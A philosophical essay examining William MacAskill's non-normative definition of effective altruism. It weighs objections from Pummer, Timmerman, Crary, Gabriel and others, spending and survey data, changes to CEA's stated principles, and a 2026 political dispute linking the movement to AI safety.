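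Berkey thinks this exception is far too large, since many people who give ineffectively care about their chosen cause. Pummer considers a stronger principle, on which the better act is required even if it demands a slightly greater sacrifice. If saving the one meant losing an arm, and saving the hundred meant losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat, saving the one would still seem wrong. Berkey answers that any argument for requiring this extra sacrifice would also support an obligation to give in the first place. He develops the objection in *Effectiveness and Demandingness* (2020).

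Pummer can accept part of this. He says it would be wrong to let a child drown to keep one's shoes clean, so he doesn't deny that people have some unconditional duties. He sets aside how much they must give. Berkey's objection does show that effective altruists can't rely on Pummer's weaker principle alone to justify most of their criticism of other people's giving.

Thomas Sinclair (2018) objects from the opposite side in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*. He argues that rescue cases support a narrower duty, based on the claims that people in need have on a rescuer. That duty would not cover every optional good deed, and it might not always require saving the greatest number. For example, a donor choosing between two orchestras might not satisfy anyone's claim with either choice, so the rescue cases would not show that she must choose the one that does more good.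 Sinclair also says that under Pummer's approach, doing the most good is the default and people are excused only when the sacrifice is large, which many opponents of consequentialism reject. In a later article, *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, he doubts that Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue* avoids controversial moral theory as intended.

This dispute illustrates why MacAskill left conditional obligations out. He notes that the obligation he considered is much stronger than the one Pummer defends, and even Pummer's has drawn objections from two directions. Pummer, Berkey and Sinclair could all use the same research on trachoma surgery without settling their disagreement.

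### Planning for one's own failings

In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, a chapter in the same volume as MacAskill's, Travis Timmerman (2019) raises a difficulty that he thinks applies whether or not the definition is normative. In his main example, Sally has $500 and wants to see a concert. If she buys her ticket today, the profits will save two lives. If she waits, nothing would stop her from giving the $500 to a charity tomorrow and saving three lives, but she would instead buy the ticket then, when the profits will save nobody.

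| What Sally does | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Buys the ticket today | 2 |
| Waits, then gives the $500 away (she could, but wouldn't) | 3 |
| Waits, then buys the ticket (what she would do) | 0 |

Philosophers called possibilists say that Sally should wait, because waiting is the first step of the best plan open to her. Actualists say that she should buy the ticket today, because she would then save two lives, whereas she would save none by waiting. Both views have awkward results. Possibilism implies that Sally should do something that will lead to the worst outcome, while actualism implies that her selfishness alone frees her from a duty to save three people, even though she could easily save them.

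Timmerman prefers a hybrid of actualism and possibilism. Sally is obliged to wait and save three, and she may deserve blame if she doesn't, but since she won't, the practical advice is to buy the ticket today. He accuses effective altruists of using whichever view suits them. They sound like actualists when critics say that effective altruism asks too much of people, and like possibilists when critics say it asks too little.

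A definition without moral claims avoids some of this, because if effective altruism is a project, it doesn't imply that Sally violates a duty or deserves blame. But Timmerman points out that anyone who adopts a goal still needs to know what would achieve it, just as someone who decides to be vegan ought, given that goal, not to eat cheese. Suppose a graduate could do a great deal of good by going into banking and donating half her salary, but would probably grow used to the money and donate very little. She is deciding between banking and a modestly useful job at a charity. Under MacAskill's definition, effective altruism involves working out how to do the most good with her resources, but the definition doesn't specify whether to count the donations she could make or the ones she would make.

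MacAskill avoids the question about blame and postpones the question about advice, which seems acceptable in a definition. MacAskill and Pummer treat disputes about risk and future people as questions for effective altruists to investigate, and they could treat the question about advice the same way, just as a definition of chess doesn't have to include the best opening move. Timmerman calls any account that takes no position "woefully incomplete". That is fair if he means an account of what effective altruists should do, but MacAskill was only trying to define the term.

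### Supporters who would add something

In *What actually is the argument for effective altruism?* (2020), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, proposed that the project be accompanied by the claim that if you want to contribute to the common good, it is a mistake not to pursue effective altruism. His argument has three premises: actions with similar costs differ greatly in how much good they do, people can find some of the best ones with reasonable effort, and these are not what well-meaning people usually do. By "mistake" he meant a failure to achieve your own aim, and he deliberately avoided calling it a breach of duty. He noted that MacAskill had argued in the *Norton Introduction to Ethics* for a moral obligation to pursue effective altruism. That argument is consistent with keeping the obligation out of the definition.

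Richard Ngo (2021), in *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, found it odd to leave morality out of the definition, since he considered a shared belief in its importance a defining characteristic of the movement in practice. He also worried that a movement can fail by demanding too little to give its members a strong sense of purpose. Ngo kept a version of Todd's claim and added a second claim that it is morally important to contribute much more to the common good if you could do so without major personal sacrifice. He left open whether "morally important" means a duty or something admirable but optional.

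A commenter replied that Todd's version was already nearly normative, because hardly anyone would admit to not caring about the common good. Ngo answered with the example of a person who cares only about the people in her own town. She wants to contribute to part of the common good, but by her own standards she makes no mistake if she ignores everyone else. Ngo's added claim is meant to apply to her too.

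Ngo's proposal is the most promising of the moral additions. "Morally important" is weaker than the duties that MacAskill found too controversial and stronger than the reason to do good that he found too weak, so neither objection clearly defeats it. But it would exclude Joan because she rejects every moral claim, even though she cares about the children she saves. MacAskill could fairly ask what the movement would gain by excluding her.

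The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a stronger claim, which he calls "beneficentrism", that helping others is deeply important and should be among the main projects of a person's life. If the definition included this claim, it would exclude the student who gives £50 a year with great care but thinks of it as a minor part of her life. Chappell describes effective altruism as a project and argues separately that decent people should share its basic goals, so his position is compatible with MacAskill's.

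Ozy Brennan's *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism*, the first in a 2025 series of posts on the definition, calls effective altruism a form of the view named in its title. But Brennan treats consequentialism as a matter of degree and says that most effective altruists are "a little bit non-consequentialist", since they would refuse to murder an innocent person even for good results. This refusal rarely matters in practice, because charity evaluators don't have to assess charities that kill people. Brennan also denies that effective altruism is utilitarianism. On this account, nearly everyone has concern for others, but effective altruists give it far more weight than loyalty, authority or purity.

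This is a plausible description of how members tend to think, but MacAskill can again separate the people from the project. An example from Brennan supports him. A parent who puts her own children first can still use GiveWell's research to decide where to send a spare $100. Brennan says she benefits from effective altruism without being an effective altruist, but under MacAskill's definition she is practising it with that $100.

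### Whether a view of the good is already a moral claim

MacAskill's definition imposes no duties, but it does include a view about what is good. In his terms this view is not a normative claim, because "these two worlds are equally good" doesn't imply that anyone should do anything. An egoist could agree that a stranger's recovery is as good as his own and still see no reason to pay for it. But some philosophers think that calling one outcome better than another just means that people have reason to prefer it. If they are right, the definition's impartial welfarism is a controversial claim about reasons.

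MacAskill could reply that the definition sets a target without making any claims. The rules of archery give ten points for hitting the centre, and an archer can aim there without believing that the centre is important. In the same way, Martin can aim at impartial wellbeing without believing that it matters.

MacAskill promises to revise the definition if the community changes its mind about what is good. If the definition only stipulated a goal, a discovery about value would be no reason to change it. The promise makes sense only if the project aims at whatever is really good and impartial welfarism is its current best guess. Even a tentative guess about what is good is a claim about value. The analogy with science has the same weakness. Physics is defined as the search for truths about nature, without reference to a particular theory. Because MacAskill's definition names a theory of value,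 it is more like defining physics as the search for those truths, "tentatively understood in Newtonian terms".

MacAskill had a moral reason for naming a theory of value in the definition: he wanted to keep white supremacists out. That alone doesn't make the definition a moral claim. Legislators have moral reasons for choosing a definition of child labour, but an inspector who reports that a factory uses child labour is stating a fact. These arguments don't refute MacAskill's narrower position that the definition contains no claim about what anyone must do. He would find it much harder to defend the view that it contains no claim about value, unless he gave up either impartial welfarism or the promise to revise it.

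## Whether the definition matches the movement

MacAskill's first test for a definition was that it should match what people in the movement do. Some critics think his definition fails this test in a way that benefits the movement. They argue that defining the project as open to every cause and method lets its members disown anything they get wrong.

A dowsing society might define its work as finding water by whatever means works best, even though its members have spent twenty years walking across fields with hazel twigs. If a geologist told them that surveys find more water, the secretary could reply that the society has always been open to surveys, so this is a debate about method and not a criticism of the society. The secretary would be right about the definition but would not have answered the geologist's criticism of what the members actually do.

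The philosopher Amia Srinivasan came close to this complaint in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. She called effective altruism a "broad church" in theory, which might even support an anti-capitalist revolution, but a conservative movement in practice. She also argued that if effective altruists say everyone must do the most good possible, they are asking for an enormous change in how people live. If they only want people to help others more effectively, she thought no decent person would object, but she couldn't see what was new about it.

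MacAskill's later definition avoids both halves of the dilemma. It includes no demands, yet many decent people would still decline the project. A woman who gives to a guide-dog charity in memory of her blind father may not want to find out whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The charge that members can disown their failures is harder to answer.

### Crary's critique

The philosopher Alice Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, looks for an objection that effective altruists could not absorb by adjusting their methods. She starts from an objection already made by economists and political theorists, that effective altruists favour simple interventions with measurable short-term results over collective efforts to change institutions. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight worked on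 farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and the other two were more concerned with transforming the system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term efforts to change the system.

Effective altruists usually answer that they should measure the effects of collective action too, which makes the objection an "internal critique" of how well they apply their own principles. Crary thinks this answer is partly right, but says it doesn't examine the assumption that people can judge an attempt to change society by its causal effects.

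She mainly criticises what she calls a "god's eye" view of morality, in which people set aside their own attachments and compare outcomes from no particular standpoint. Drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, she argues that people need particular sensitivities to recognise what matters, including, in unjust societies, an appreciation of what marginalised people suffer. For example, an inspector could study a slaughterhouse's wages and accident records without learning that the foremen humiliate the workers, and even if he saw it happen, he might mistake it for banter.

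On this view, acting rightly means responding justly to the situation, which sometimes involves promoting other people's wellbeing and sometimes giving people what they are owed. Suppose a man repays £500 he owes a neighbour instead of sending it to a malaria charity. Many effective altruists would say that he was right to repay the debt, although the charity would have done more good with the money. Crary would say that if he was right to repay it, the result is not morally worse than if he had donated, and that there is no further standard of "most good" that he failed to meet.

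If Crary is right, part (i) of MacAskill's definition has nothing to maximize, and effective altruists could not fix that by choosing different charities. So this objection is not internal. It is also hard to accept, because if a child dies whom the £500 would have saved, something bad has happened even if the man did nothing wrong.

Crary allows people to talk about good outcomes when they are trying to benefit others. Someone handing out 1,000 bednets can therefore ask which village has the most malaria. CEA's 2017 phrase, "benefit others as much as possible", describes that question fairly well. MacAskill replaced it with "the good" to be more precise, which made the definition more vulnerable to Crary's criticism.

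Crary (2024) also disputes the definition's other key words, "reason" and "evidence", which she says effective altruists use to mean a highly technical programme of randomized trials, or something similar, and the metrics of welfare economics. MacAskill's wording is broader, and an anthropologist's account of life in the slaughterhouse could count as evidence under it. But his formal condition makes the value of an outcome depend only on individuals' wellbeing. An activist who thinks a racial hierarchy is bad in itself, apart from its effects on wellbeing, would have to put that belief aside while taking part. This supports Crary's scepticism about the movement's diversity efforts. She says effective altruists cannot make room for people who, on reflection, think the movement's principles are wrong.

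Crary's charge of "moral corruption" is partly a claim about consequences. She thinks effective altruism has succeeded because it is compatible with the economic institutions that cause some of the suffering it addresses. But she grants that welfare reforms can reduce animals' pain, and that they might either hasten the end of factory farming or help it survive. Effective altruists could investigate which is more likely without giving up any part of the definition.

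### Systemic change

MacAskill says the most common criticism of effective altruism is that it ignores systemic change. He quotes the philosopher Brian Leiter, who wrote in *Effective Altruist Philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2015) that most human misery has systemic causes, which political change can address and charity never does. Leiter concluded that all money and effort should go towards political reform. He added that the group did not rule out donations for political change, according to Alexander Dietz, the doctoral student who had told him about it.

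Leiter's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Even if bad government causes most poverty, a donor with £100 has to ask how much an extra £100 would improve the government, and what else the money could do in the meantime.

MacAskill replies first that effective altruists are open to systemic change in principle. They are cause-neutral, meaning open to working on any problem, and means-neutral, meaning open to any method that violates no side constraint. If a political campaign would do the most good in expectation, it is the best option by their own standards. He accepts that they may be neglecting good campaigns, perhaps one for an international law against buying natural resources from dictatorships, but he calls this "an in-house dispute" about how to promote wellbeing. He also suggests that they may neglect this campaign because it would almost certainly fail, and even a success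 would come decades from now, when there will probably be much less extreme poverty.

His other reply is that effective altruists pursue systemic change in practice. They have funded groups that support migration from poor countries to rich ones, promoted a different voting system, and advised the World Bank and Downing Street. He also mentions The Humane League, which lobbied large food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Crary lists it among the six organisations that work within industrial farming. MacAskill counts a lasting change in how companies treat hens as systemic, but Crary wants to change the system that keeps hens for profit.

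Gabriel and McElwee (2019) make a more careful version of the objection in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, a chapter in the same volume as MacAskill's. They argue that effective altruists working on poverty choose low-value, high-confidence projects, although medium-value, medium-confidence political projects are quite likely to be better in expectation. The invented figures below illustrate their argument.

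| Use of £1 million | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| Campaign for fairer trade rules | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Work to prevent human extinction | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

A simple preference for certainty can't explain why effective altruists neglect the trade campaign, because they fund work on extinction risks as well as bednets. Someone who disliked uncertainty would choose only the bednets. Gabriel and McElwee attribute the neglect to a preference for political neutrality, which they call understandable but misguided.

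### Whether it is an in-house dispute

A lasting pattern of choices counts against a project itself if the pattern comes from something the project's definition requires, because anyone who takes up the project will tend to repeat it. If the pattern comes from who joined or who provides the money, it counts only against the people carrying out the project, since others could do it better.

MacAskill's definition does not include a wish to stay politically neutral. That wish does not come from a lack of political opinions, since 70% of members leaned left in a 2024 survey cited by Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The survey also found that 68.8% were male and 75% white, so a narrow range of experience may also affect what members notice. If either explanation is correct, MacAskill can fairly call the dispute internal to the movement.

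Srinivasan traces the problem to something closer to the definition, the need to calculate. She describes how MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. He started from the fact that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs, and estimated the expected value of her running at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone could do the same sum for a would-be revolutionary. Part (i) of the definition requires people to compare options, and they will be drawn to the ones they can estimate. Still, effective altruists accept very rough guesses when they work on extinction risk, so they could accept them for politics too.

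In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Gabriel argues that cause-neutrality may itself make effective altruists bad at systemic change. Abolitionists and civil rights campaigners committed to one goal. They built expertise, won admirers through their integrity, persisted when the odds were poor and noticed opportunities because they kept applying pressure. People who change causes whenever the evidence changes may give up too soon. MacAskill can't blame this on the movement's members, because he says cause-neutrality follows from two parts of his definition, maximizing and impartial welfarism.

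MacAskill could answer that people can be neutral when they choose a cause and loyal to it afterwards, just as parents can compare every school in town and then keep their child at one for seven years. Gabriel himself notes that the movement has organisations devoted to single causes, and he recommends a division of labour. The definition therefore permits long campaigns, but a campaigner who would leave if another cause came to rank higher may struggle to win her allies' trust.

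The in-house reply is also weak because MacAskill relies on the movement's habits when he limits "the good" to wellbeing, so he can't treat those habits as irrelevant when critics point to the lack of political work. If members almost never funded political work, his first test would favour adding "by non-political means" to the definition. His case therefore depends on what members fund, and their being open to political work in principle is not enough.

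### Causes, careers and money

MacAskill's spending figures come mainly from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 it spent about $281 million.

| Area | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 118 | 42% |
| Risks from advanced AI | 43 | 15% |
| Scientific research | 36 | 13% |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | 28 | 10% |
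| Farm animal welfare | 27 | 10% |
| Criminal justice reform | 10 | 4% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 9 | 3% |
| Other, including land use, immigration and economic policy | 10 | 4% |

Only criminal justice reform and the last row are openly political, and together they make up about 7% of the total. The true share could be lower, because the last row also includes money for promoting effective altruism, or higher, because some of the spending on animals, AI and biosecurity went towards influencing companies and governments. These figures refute the claim that effective altruists ignore political change, but not Gabriel and McElwee's claim that they do too little to bring it about.

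MacAskill gets a larger share by also using a broader sense of "systemic change" that covers any one-off investment with lasting benefits. This includes scientific research and all work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. But Leiter and Srinivasan were not complaining about a lack of scientific research.

The figures are better evidence against the idea that effective altruism is just about poverty. In the 2017 community survey, 41% of respondents named extreme poverty as a top priority, 16% named AI and 10% named animal welfare. The answers MacAskill reports add up to 122%, so some respondents must have named more than one cause. Donors gave roughly $2 million through the Effective Altruism Funds that year, 48% of it for global health and development. Poverty was the largest cause on both measures, but its share was below half on each.

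His evidence on careers is more mixed. He reports that 80,000 Hours recommended long-term earning to give to only about 15% of altruistic graduates who would be happy in many kinds of work. Yet 36% of respondents to the 2015 survey planned to earn to give, more than chose any other path, while 25% chose research and 13% non-profit work. MacAskill is right that most members had other plans. But critics had some basis for associating the movement with earning to give, which 80,000 Hours has admitted it promoted too heavily in its early years.

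The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, last updated in November 2026, states that more than 60% of the grant money from organisations associated with effective altruism between 2012 and 2023 went to global health and development. MacAskill's 42% covers one funder in one year, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the share rose after 2017. A twelve-year total also doesn't show whether the share changed recently. If a funder with a constant budget gave 70% to health for eleven years and 30% in the twelfth, the share over the whole period would still be about 67%.

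In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) draw on interviews and documents about tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They report that many organisations moved their focus from global poverty to AI risk. This fits MacAskill's definition, since a movement that existed to fight poverty could hardly have made that change and remained the same movement.

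The study by Taillandier and colleagues also has examples of members following the evidence and of members tiring of it. Giving What We Can revised its 2009 estimate for deworming in 2012, after reviewers found errors in the figures behind it, and a leading deworming charity lost its place among GiveWell's top charities in 2022. But one person told the researchers that effective altruists had "gotten tired of that level of rigour, frankly". Another compared expected values for the far future to "magic numbers". If many members felt this way, openness to different causes would describe the movement better than "evidence and careful reasoning" would.

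### How CEA's wording changed

In December 2025 the 2017 definition and its five guiding principles were still on CEA's website, under the heading *What is effective altruism?* The press kit of November 2026 repeats the 2017 sentence in its account of CEA's history but lists four different "core principles":

- Scope sensitivity: giving priority to actions that benefit more lives.
- Impartiality: giving no extra weight to people who are similar to us or live nearby.
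- Scout mindset: trying to find the truth instead of defending existing beliefs.
- Recognition of tradeoffs: accepting that supporting one cause means not supporting another.

The core principles in CEA's press kit are mostly about how to compare ways of helping, whereas the 2017 guiding principles were mostly about how members should behave. CEA introduces the core principles as examples, so it may not have abandoned the earlier ones. But MacAskill had cited the guiding principles as evidence of a strong norm against thinking that the ends justify the means, and the core principles omit integrity and include no such norm.

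The kit also describes effective altruism as a "moral framework" that combines "the belief that helping others is important" with principles for doing it well. MacAskill's definition does not require that belief. Martin, who ranks charities for fun, would meet the definition but not the kit's description. Joan, who rejects all moral claims, would not meet the description either if "important" means morally important.

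Calling effective altruism a "moral framework" is a small but real departure from the non-normative definition. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could have been simplifying for journalists, since it also uses "project", "research field" and "movement" in the same document. It also says that effective altruism neither requires giving nor prescribes an amount, so it still leaves out any duty to make sacrifices, the omission MacAskill defended most firmly. But "moral framework" is no easier to understand than "project", and CEA uses the phrase when answering whether effective altruism is just utilitarianism. In their encyclopedia entry, MacAskill and Pummer called equating the two a category mistake, because effective altruism is an activity and not a theory. CEA can't easily say that about something it calls a moral framework, and instead points out that many members also care about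 rights, freedom and equality for their own sake.

CEA's answer on systemic change is also more modest than MacAskill's. CEA says that effective altruism began with proven "downstream" measures, such as health treatments, and that many members now also work "upstream" on policy. Srinivasan's complaint therefore looks fairer as a description of the movement in 2015.

Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* is closer to the chapter. It has the same two parts and shares the phrase "careful reasoning". It leaves out the clause about impartial welfarism and presents effective altruism "first and foremost" as a question.

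### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" after several AI company leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traced the push for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The officials were using "effective altruism" to mean the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should restrain it.

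Other critics also defined the movement by its connection with AI but accused it of nearly the opposite. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that it had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Crary (2026), in the April talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, traced effective altruism partly to online discussions about AI in the 2000s. She said that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the phrase in 2007 and that Toby Ord was active on one of his blogs by 2009. But the early users of a name don't determine what it means now, and Crary granted that effective altruism itself "wasn't AI-oriented".

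Defenders replied that effective altruism is a question. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, wrote that people were judging the movement by its loudest minority and that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Jamil made the same argument on Singer's newsletter and rejected the phrase "putting shrimp over families", from a memo circulating in the White House. Under MacAskill's definition, they are right that effective altruism includes no view about AI. Someone who studied the evidence, decided that the danger was negligible and gave everything to malaria charities would be practising it just as fully.

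That reply is less useful against complaints about conduct. In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. A donor can ask how to do the most good and sincerely conclude that she should fund her friends. But if donors keep reaching that answer, outsiders have reason to doubt how carefully they are reasoning. Careful reasoning is part of the definition, so the definition gives critics a standard that members can fail to meet.

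The question is also less neutral than its defenders suggest. MacAskill's formal condition excludes anyone who gives extra weight to compatriots' wellbeing, and CEA now lists impartiality as a core principle. The officials were arguing about AI policy, but someone who thinks Americans should give more weight to American lives does have to choose between that belief and effective altruism as MacAskill defines it.
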